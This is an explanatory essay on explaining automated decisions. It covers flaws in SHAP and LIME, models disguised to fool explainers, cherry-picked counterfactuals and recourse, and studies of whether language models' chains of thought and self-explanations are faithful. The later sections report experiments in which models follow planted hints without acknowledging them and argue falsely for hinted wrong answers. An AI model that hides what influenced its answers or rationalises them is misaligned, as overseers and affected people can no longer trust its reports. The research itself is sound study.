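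These questions are about small changes near the case, while SHAP measures the distance from a baseline that may be far away. The result is not an objection to using SHAP to explain that distance, but people often want to know about changes. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. They advise running the model repeatedly with altered inputs. In one example, with ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a small change in the features mattered, with no false alarms.

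Another series of papers tests SHAP against a logical standard, on which a feature is irrelevant if it plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can get the largest score, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models whose only relevant feature gets zero. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every homeowner, with or without savings. It predicts 0% for tenants with savings and 40% for tenants without, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. A homeowner with savings gets a SHAP score of 0 for owning a home and −5 for having savings, although savings make no difference to any homeowner's prediction. The scores correctly add up to the 5 points by which his risk is below the average of 15%, but SHAP attributes all 5 points to savings because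 savings lower the predicted risk for tenants. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such failures in general to SHAP's averaging over regions of the data that have no bearing on the prediction.

Overlapping features cause a further problem. If income and savings carry almost the same information, one model may rely mostly on income while an equally good one relies mostly on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the bank replaces one with the other, so an applicant could get a different main reason after routine retraining, even if his score had not changed. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models. The bank can avoid both problems only by not ranking the two features against each other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases, where "complete" means that it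 puts every pair of features in order. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

### Explainers with something to hide

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, asked what a dishonest person producing an explanation could do. They built two models that decided purely by race, one using data on defendants and the other using data on crime in American communities, and a third that decided purely by gender, using data on German loan applicants. They were then able to disguise the models because LIME and SHAP run a model on artificial cases that often look unlike real ones.

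LIME ranked a harmless decoy feature as the most important in every test case for the two racist models, and in 91% of cases for the sexist one. SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the disguise removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but with two decoys it did so in only 67% and 71%. The versions built to fool SHAP also matched the original biased decisions only 75% to 91% of the time, while those built to fool LIME matched them every time.

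Researchers have since looked for defences. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found that a new quality measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the false ones. *ExpProof* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to explanations. These proofs let a company prove a statement about a secret model without revealing the model, so a bank could show that it ran the explanation method it claimed to run. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), detection methods cannot eliminate all explanations that make a model look fairer than it is.

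A bank may not need a disguise, because it can pick an explanation that suits it when challenged, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. It can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and even the model, and defend each choice as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one person's result from one model and got clearly different lists. In an artificial example with two population groups, comparing a person only with members of his own group moved almost all the weight from one feature to another. In the loan table, a bank that did not want to discuss its treatment of poor applicants could compare each of them with other poor applicants, and income would get zero points without any error in the arithmetic.

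Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model herself. She would have to run the model to check the explanations, and if she can run it, she doesn't need them. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since an attribution may suggest a test she would not have thought of. But she can produce that attribution herself, choosing her own method and comparison group, and Bordt and colleagues' main concern is that the bank should not make those choices. The applicant is in a weaker position because he usually can't run the model. Freiesleben and colleagues show that even a LIME result that defies common sense would reveal only an error somewhere near his case, which may not affect his own refusal.

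### Where attribution has helped

Bordt and colleagues exempt situations in which everyone wants the same thing, such as developers looking for faults in their own model. Ribeiro and colleagues provided early evidence that explanations can help people find such faults. They deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

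The same paper describes a less contrived fault. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist was right 94% of the time on posts held out from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. On a new collection of web pages, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's lists to choose words to remove, and the retrained classifiers did better on the new pages. Each round took a person less than four minutes on average.

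Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but a fault in a credit model may be much harder to recognise, particularly if it lies in a combination of features that each look reasonable. Still, a developer can use attributions that would be too unreliable for an applicant, because she can test whatever they suggest. If LIME points to snow, she can collect pictures of wolves on grass to test the model, and she loses little time if the lead is false. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which explains models of students' learning, includes a test of this kind. The test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, retrains the model, and checks whether performance falls by more than it does under competing rankings. The paper does not claim that the size of each attribution is stable.

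Auditors can also use attributions to test for unequal treatment. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes SHAP values in such a test and finds them more stable for this purpose than LIME's. The auditor chooses the method and looks for a pattern across many people, so less depends on any one person's attributions.

The form of the model also matters. If the loan formula had no interaction term, the Shapley shares against an applicant with no marks and the coefficients of the linear fit would both be 10, 10 and 5. For models with interactions, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* separates what a feature does by itself from what it does in combination. For the loan, this would mean reporting 10 points for income, 10 for credit use, 5 for history and another 20 for having both low income and high credit use. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead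 gives shares to groups of features, and proves that this can succeed in simple cases where shares for single features fail. The applicant would learn that income and credit use together account for 40 points. Neither approach has to split the 20 points equally between income and credit use.

A baseline is easiest to choose when the question already specifies one. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain why a bank's latest forecast of its losses differs from the previous one. The earlier forecast is the obvious baseline, because the bank's staff want to know which inputs changed the result. A director could ask a similar question if management's model scored one company above another. With the lower-scoring company as the baseline, the Shapley values would show her which differences between the two produced the gap in their scores,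 and she could then check whether those differences were real.

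## What does "you would have been approved if" tell you?

The refused applicant may care more about what would have got him the loan than about his 20 points for low income. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The other inputs stay the same, and ideally the change is as small as possible. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving such explanations to anyone who asks about an automated decision. In their example, a bank refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works.

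### Searching for the smallest change

In training, a program keeps the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data. It looks for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered record, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real record and the altered one. λ sets how much reaching the wanted output matters. The program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can get stuck on a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

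Someone has to decide how to measure distance, since £1,000 of income and a year of credit history have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then add up the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only a few features change.

They tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student, with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, was predicted to get below-average grades. With a cruder measure of distance, the search proposed raising the grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. With the recommended measure, the search left the grade average unchanged and proposed raising the exam score to 34.9.

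### Two true letters

In the loan model, the simplest measure of distance is the number of marks that change. Removing either the low-income mark or the high-credit-use mark would bring the applicant down to 25% and get him the loan. Removing the short-history mark would leave him at 50%, still above the bank's limit.

The bank could therefore write "we would have approved you if your income had not been low" or "we would have approved you if you had used less of your credit". Both statements are true of the model and each describes a change to one mark, so whoever writes the letter, or programs the software that writes it, chooses which to give.

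The choice matters because an applicant who is about to get a raise needs to hear about income, while one with savings that could pay off his debts needs to hear about credit use. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) write in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a bank must either find out more about the applicant's life to pick the more useful letter, or pick without asking and so decide for him what is best. They also point out that an explanation chosen because it is easy to act on may leave out features that counted heavily against the applicant.

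The bank can also choose which explanation to give based on its own interest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have told her about gender.

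The paper defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not come first in the provider's own ranking. But a lender can look at the candidate explanations before announcing a ranking. In another of the paper's examples, ranking by the number of changed features puts an explanation involving gender first, while ranking by a standard measure of distance puts one without gender first. Even auditors with full access to the procedure may not notice that the ranking was chosen afterwards, so the paper recommends fixing a reproducible procedure in advance.

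Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This would solve the problem for the loan applicant, who could receive both letters. But if a model used hundreds of features, somebody would still have to choose which counterfactuals to send.

### A changed record is not advice

Both letters describe a different record, but neither tells the applicant how to achieve it. He could raise his income by changing jobs, getting a raise or working longer hours, and each of these may affect other features. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. If a man takes a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, so the lender may still refuse him. If he waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and he may need less extra income than the letter said.

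*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example. A model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose that people in her position save 30% of what they earn. A raise of $10,000 would then add $3,000 to her balance and be enough for approval, since 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The salary counterfactual overstates the raise she needs by $15,000.

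Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the easiest set of actions instead of the nearest record. For each set, they work out how the person's whole record would change, including knock-on effects, and check whether the model would approve it. They prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes do not affect any others.

Their method requires a causal model of how the features affect one another, which lenders rarely have. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They also had in mind people checking their records for mistakes, for whom the simpler method is the right one. If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income, correcting the figure will not change the applicant's savings. The applicant needs the causal method only if he wants to know what to do to get approved.

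### When the model changes

Even good advice is reliable only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant comes back. Suppose he gets a better-paid job and loses the low-income mark, but the bank has retrained its model. The new model adds 16 points for high credit use instead of 10. He scores 10 + 16 + 5 = 31%, and the bank refuses him again.

In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated counterfactuals for neural networks and then changed the networks in eight ways, for example by retraining them on a resample of the data or with a different design. On a credit dataset, only 52% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked on average. Even the most disruptive kind of change altered only about 5% of the networks' predictions across the study's four datasets. But a search for the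 smallest change to an application tends to stop just past the line between refusal and approval, where a slight shift in the network is enough to undo the approval. Counterfactuals from RobX, a method that looks for safer positions, almost always survived, but the changes it required were more than twice as large.

People who follow the advice can also make it obsolete. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) imagine an insurer whose model predicts lower risk for minivan owners, because careful drivers tend to own minivans. A careless driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction but drives no better. Once many people have done this, owning a minivan no longer indicates careful driving, and a retrained model will no longer predict lower risk for minivan owners.

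König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, tested the effect using data on college grades. When they refitted a model on data that included people who had followed standard counterfactual advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall for people whose advice was limited to causes of the real outcome. The researchers had deliberately made the non-causal changes easier so that the standard methods would recommend them, and the size of the drop may not be typical.

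Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep the old model for people it has already advised, or promise by contract to approve them if they make the change within a set time. This would protect the applicant but expose the bank to risk, because he might remove the high-credit-use mark by moving his debt to a lender that does not report it, without becoming more likely to repay. In a 2021 paper, König and colleagues recommend guaranteeing only advice that improves the real outcome, and giving a fuller account of the model to people who want to examine it.

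### Which faulty decisions can a counterfactual reveal?

A person who thinks the refusal was wrong wants evidence instead of advice. Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual gives her grounds to demand that the institution revoke its decision. They set a fairly low standard, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review. They discuss three kinds of faulty decision.

Counterfactuals are most useful when a decision depended on something it should not have, such as race. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough grounds for a complaint by itself, even if it does not describe the smallest change that would have got the person an interview. The dependence on race is just as objectionable if one more year of experience would also have been enough.

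The person often needs facts beyond the counterfactual. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skilled service jobs. Besides showing that a better test result would have got him an interview, he would have to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his result and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another candidate could receive the same counterfactual but have no such reports.

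An explanation that does not mention race is no evidence that race was irrelevant. When Wachter and colleagues tested explanations of five predictions from the same network, those for the two black students changed their race as well as their exam scores, while those for the three white students changed only the scores. A model might also reject a black woman whom it would have accepted only as a white man, in which case changing her race or gender alone would not change the decision. Checking for this requires testing combinations of changes. Two suspect features with one alternative each give three combinations, and five give 31.

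A model can also use a reasonable pattern that does not fit the person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would be different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has grounds to suspect that his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong. He could notice this only if he received the counterfactual about diet and knew enough medicine to see what was wrong with it. Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical because, as with LIME, the error may lie in a case near his rather than in his own.

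Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in the data. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records put her debts too high relative to her income. She would spot the mistake if her explanation mentioned that ratio, but it might not. The loan applicant has the same problem if a clerk has dropped a digit from his income. He would notice the mistake if he got the letter about income, but the equally true letter about credit use would lead him to pay his debts instead.

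Huang and Grote propose that the bank show people their records and ask whether the records are correct. This is clearly better than a counterfactual for a short application form. But Wachter and colleagues were thinking of companies that hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and there a counterfactual at least suggests which items to check first.

### Letting people ask their own questions

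Because no procedure can pick the right counterfactual for everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Behm could ask about his test result and then about his race. The institution would be less able to choose explanations that suit it, and people could use what they know about their own lives. The loan applicant could ask what would have happened with a normal income, even if the bank's letter had mentioned only credit use.

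However, people may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all his habits but not which one is causing it. They suggest publishing the features that most affect the model's recommendations on average, and providing case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help people choose their questions. Case workers would probably help most, but they are expensive, and counterfactual explanations were meant to be cheap.

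The answers also reveal how the model decides. If the loan applicant asks about removing each of his three marks, he learns that the bank would approve him if either the low income or the high credit use were removed, but not if only the short history were. Assuming that fewer marks never hurt an applicant, he can now work out the bank's decision for all eight kinds of applicant, though not their scores. Working out a large model's decisions would take far more questions, but applicants could pool their answers. Outsiders might also be able to use the answers to infer private information about other people. Methods for preventing this work only if the number of questions is limited, and a tighter limit makes it less likely that someone with a valid complaint will find the evidence for it.

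Finally, people who know what a model rewards can manipulate it, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already privileged are better placed to do so. They leave open how much of this harm is acceptable. But the danger of manipulation depends on the question. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved him without his debts can hide the debts, but one who learns that it would have approved him if he were white can't use that to manipulate the model. A bank could therefore safely answer more questions about features that people can't change, although it may be especially reluctant to do so, since the answers could be used against it in court.

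## Can a language model state its own reasons?

A person can ask a language model for its reasons, whereas feature attributions and counterfactuals come from programs that examine a model from outside. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Suppose a loan officer gives one the refused applicant's file and asks for a recommendation. It may write that she should refuse him because a low income combined with heavy use of credit makes default likely. If she asks what would change the recommendation, it will answer that too.

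Researchers call such an account a self-explanation. It is the closest thing a model offers to the reasons the officer might give. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and it has learned from human writing what people usually say about refused loans. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because they doubt that a model can access the process that produced its answer. People, too, can sincerely defend choices they never made, but researchers can at least rerun a model's decision.

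### Reasoning before the answer, explanation after it

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Models trained to write long chains of thought are called reasoning models. A model predicts each word from the text before it, including what it has already written, so this reasoning can influence the recommendation. An explanation written after the recommendation cannot have influenced it, but may still correctly report what did.

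A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it by altering that reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, then letting the model continue and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early study that did this with Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

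A researcher can change a language model's input to test the explanation it writes after making a recommendation. If adding a remark to a loan file changes the recommendation, a faithful explanation should mention the remark. She can test reasoning written before the recommendation in the same way. She can also use either text to predict what the model will recommend for other applicants, and then check her predictions.

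Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short pieces of artificial reasoning into the chains of thought of three reasoning models. The insertions reliably changed the models' answers. When the models were asked to explain the changed answers, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme insertions did not disclose the influence, and the models gave unrelated reasons instead. A model can therefore follow its written reasoning and then leave it out of its explanation. The 90% figure applies to extreme, planted material, and ordinary explanations may omit important influences less often.

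### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test of written reasoning in 2023. According to Young, they added features to their prompts that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers or a suggestion from an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured answer, but their reasoning did not mention the added feature.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It added hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, together with the answer. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included the one about unauthorised access,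 the figures were 41% and 19%. The reasoning that omitted hints was substantially longer on average, so the models were not leaving them out to save space.

Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced when it switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model's reasoning had acknowledged the hint.

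On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge more hints. In DeepSeek and Qwen, the two families where Young compared an older model with a newer one, the newer model acknowledged more.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but that does not mean that models became more open in a year. R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to R1, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition also mattered within Young's own study, which scored the same reasoning in two ways:

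| What the hint was | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search backed by three other models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

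The second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and used the other models only when it found none. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought can note that a professor prefers B, go through the chemistry, and present B as following from it. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a reader would conclude that the professor's opinion had made no difference.

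A person who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are usually short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning, so these counts do not establish Young's suggestion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Either way, a loan officer who sees only the final answer may not learn what influenced it.

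### What does an omission prove?

Even when a model's reasoning leaves out one influence, the rest of the reasoning may still have affected the recommendation. Suppose the loan file contains a note that a senior colleague would refuse this applicant. The model writes about his income and his debts, never mentions the note, and recommends refusal. The note alone may have determined the recommendation, in which case the paragraphs about income were a rationalisation. Or the note may have made the model slightly more likely, at each step, to write about his debts rather than his steady job, and those steps then led to the refusal. The reasoning would then be biased and incomplete, but the debts would have helped produce the recommendation. A hint test counts the reasoning as unfaithful in both cases because it omits the note.

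The omission need not be concealment either. Developers usually train reasoning models to reach correct answers, so the models learn to write what helps with that, such as intermediate results, and repeating a hint seldom helps. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may have to reveal what it relies on. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help detect dangerous behaviour even if it omits some of what influenced the answer.

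This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether, but it does not help an applicant who needs to know whether, as he suspects, one improper factor changed the outcome. A bias that affects many small steps may even be harder to detect than a crude rationalisation, since each step can be reasonable by itself.

Hint tests also become less informative as models improve. They can measure whether a model acknowledges a hint's influence only when the hint changes the model's answer, and such hints change newer models' answers less often. A low number of unacknowledged hints might then mean only that the hints had stopped changing answers.

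### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

A loan officer who gives a reason for refusing one applicant also commits herself to applying it to similar applicants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question.

They used seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving a company, income, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit one of two groups of people. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset, with the cases in each pair differing in at most two features. They drew the second case from the dataset instead of inventing it because artificial changes can create medically impossible patients.

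Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the first question in each pair and explained their answers. Five language models then acted as observers. Each predicted how the first model would answer the second question, once knowing only its first answer and once after also reading its explanation. The researchers compared both predictions with what the model actually answered, and calculated a gain:

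gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observers predict 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanations eliminated 30% of the observers' errors. A gain of zero would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain would mean they made the predictions worse.

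Explanations from all 18 models helped. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, corresponding to gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Very small models did worst, but among the commercial models, larger ones had no clear advantage. The subject made more difference. The average gain across models was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas.

Part of the remaining gap is due to chance, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. To see how much, the researchers had two of the models answer the questions many times. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the gap had other causes.

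Some explanations misled the observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. Across the ten models with listed results, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. The two smallest models had the highest rates, and the strongest models mostly had rates between 6% and 8%.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a vehicle going straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men, although its first explanation had not mentioned sex.

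This was not typical of the misleading explanations. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble describing how they use relevant features, rather than because they hide social biases. This describes the average case, but an applicant who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading.

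### Does a model know something about itself?

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different developer's family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher gain in all five families, even when the other model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The advantage in the other families was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

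The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider cannot get from their inputs and answers. Some of that knowledge may come from the chain of thought, which the outsider had not seen. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage over the outsider, and they do not write a chain of thought.

A model would not have to observe its own calculation to have this advantage. If training has made it give unusual weight to a patient's age, the same tendency could affect both its diagnosis and its explanation of the diagnosis. An outsider with different tendencies might write about cholesterol. The model's explanation would then be informative about its tendencies without reporting what happened in this case, which may be enough to predict what the model will do next.

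The advantage is also small. Outsiders' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on people, outsiders guessed what had influenced the participants about as well as the participants themselves did. Models do a little better than outsiders, but another model could provide most of what makes their explanations useful.

### Supplying what the model said was missing

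Some stated reasons can be tested more directly. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that a fact is missing, a researcher can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) tried this with six open models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, using a quiz where the "candidates" were possible answers, each with a short profile.

Llama-3.1-8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to the profile saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football league, the model kept its original answer. The stated reason had affected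 the model's answer, although it was a poor reason because *The Hole in the Wall* was not one of the two films in the question.

Over many questions the results were mixed. In the main comparison, three models chose among four options, and the two kinds of sentence had different effects in only 32 of about 380 cases. In 25 of these, the model switched to the rejected option after the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence, and in the other 7 it did the reverse. The difference was still statistically significant after a correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The split was 32 to 15 with six options and 10 to 6 with three other models, but neither difference was significant after the correction.

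If a missing fact is a general criterion, supplying it should also help an option the model had not mentioned. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect this effect. The effect was not significant after correction when there were four options, and it depended on a single model when there were six.

The strongest result was unrelated to the content of the reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence moved the model to an option more often if the model had named that option as rejected (36 cases against 9). The option a model names as rejected is probably its second choice, so a small disturbance there may be enough to change the outcome. The sentences with the missing facts also differed from the irrelevant ones in how naturally they fitted the text, and the main effect was weaker in the cases where this difference was smallest. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether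 the stated reasons caused the original decisions.

When a model's output listed a specific fact as missing from a profile, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time. This simpler finding may be more useful to someone who has to rely on a model, because a reader can catch such errors without running an experiment.

Suppose a director asks a language model to compare two companies, and the stated reason for rejecting one is that the file contains no audited accounts. She can first check the file. If the accounts are missing, she can add them and ask again, then do a separate run with an irrelevant document of similar length instead. If only the accounts change the recommendation, this shows that they affect it now, but not that their absence explains the first recommendation. She should repeat both runs several times because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, removing a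 comma can change a language model's answer.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The loan officer could also ask the model to find, as the search program in the previous section did, a small change to the file that would reverse its recommendation. She can then give the changed file back to the model and see whether the recommendation changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten open models. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another, and then edited the text to change their own answer.

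Among models with 1 billion to just over 70 billion weights, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of edits that worked. This trend cannot continue indefinitely, since the share cannot exceed 100%. The edits of larger models also fell more often on the words that people had marked as the evidence.

When the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first and then change it, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but they reversed the verdict less often. An officer who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have preferred these less faithful ones.

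Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found a comparable problem in models' reports about their own condition. Four leading models had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission, and they rated their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but did nothing for the task. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used it, while a tool with a neutral description had much less effect. In two of the four models, an instruction to ignore such language did not remove the effect. The models were rating a supposed inner state, not giving reasons for a decision, so the results are only indirect evidence about the loan case. But they show that the wording of a prompt can change a model's self-report when its situation has not changed.

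Given such results, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should treat a self-explanation as an argument to assess, not as a report. The loan officer can check the argument's premises, as she could a colleague's, without knowing what influenced the model. This is sensible advice for a single decision, but she cannot predict from the argument what the model will do with the next file, and Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

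### Training a model to mention what influenced it

Developers can try to make stated reasons more faithful through training. Anthropic first tried this indirectly, by rewarding Claude for correct answers to hard problems in mathematics and programming, hoping that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also reveal more in it. At first, the share of hints that the reasoning mentioned rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. But it levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

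In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often gave false arguments for the wrong answer. For example, when a hint pointed to fish as the answer to a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer, the model argued at length that fish increases the risk and never mentioned the hint.

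*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that directly rewards a model for faithful explanations. A program inserts a word or phrase into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. For example, a question may ask why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the program adds the word "secretly", the model might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not, so it can't earn the reward every time by mentioning every insertion.

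The researchers trained two models with about 8 billion weights each. They measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to as much as 0.691 on question sets they had kept out of training. They also tried teaching the models, from examples, to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models became good at this, but their explanations still failed to mention those insertions. So a model can have usable information about what affects its answers without including it in the reasons it gives.

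The method has so far worked mainly for the kind of influence used in training. After training on random insertions, one of the two models became somewhat better at mentioning a user's stated opinion, but the other did not. Training on opinions did not carry over to random insertions. A bank that trained a model this way could not assume that the model's explanations would mention the effect of an applicant's name or address.

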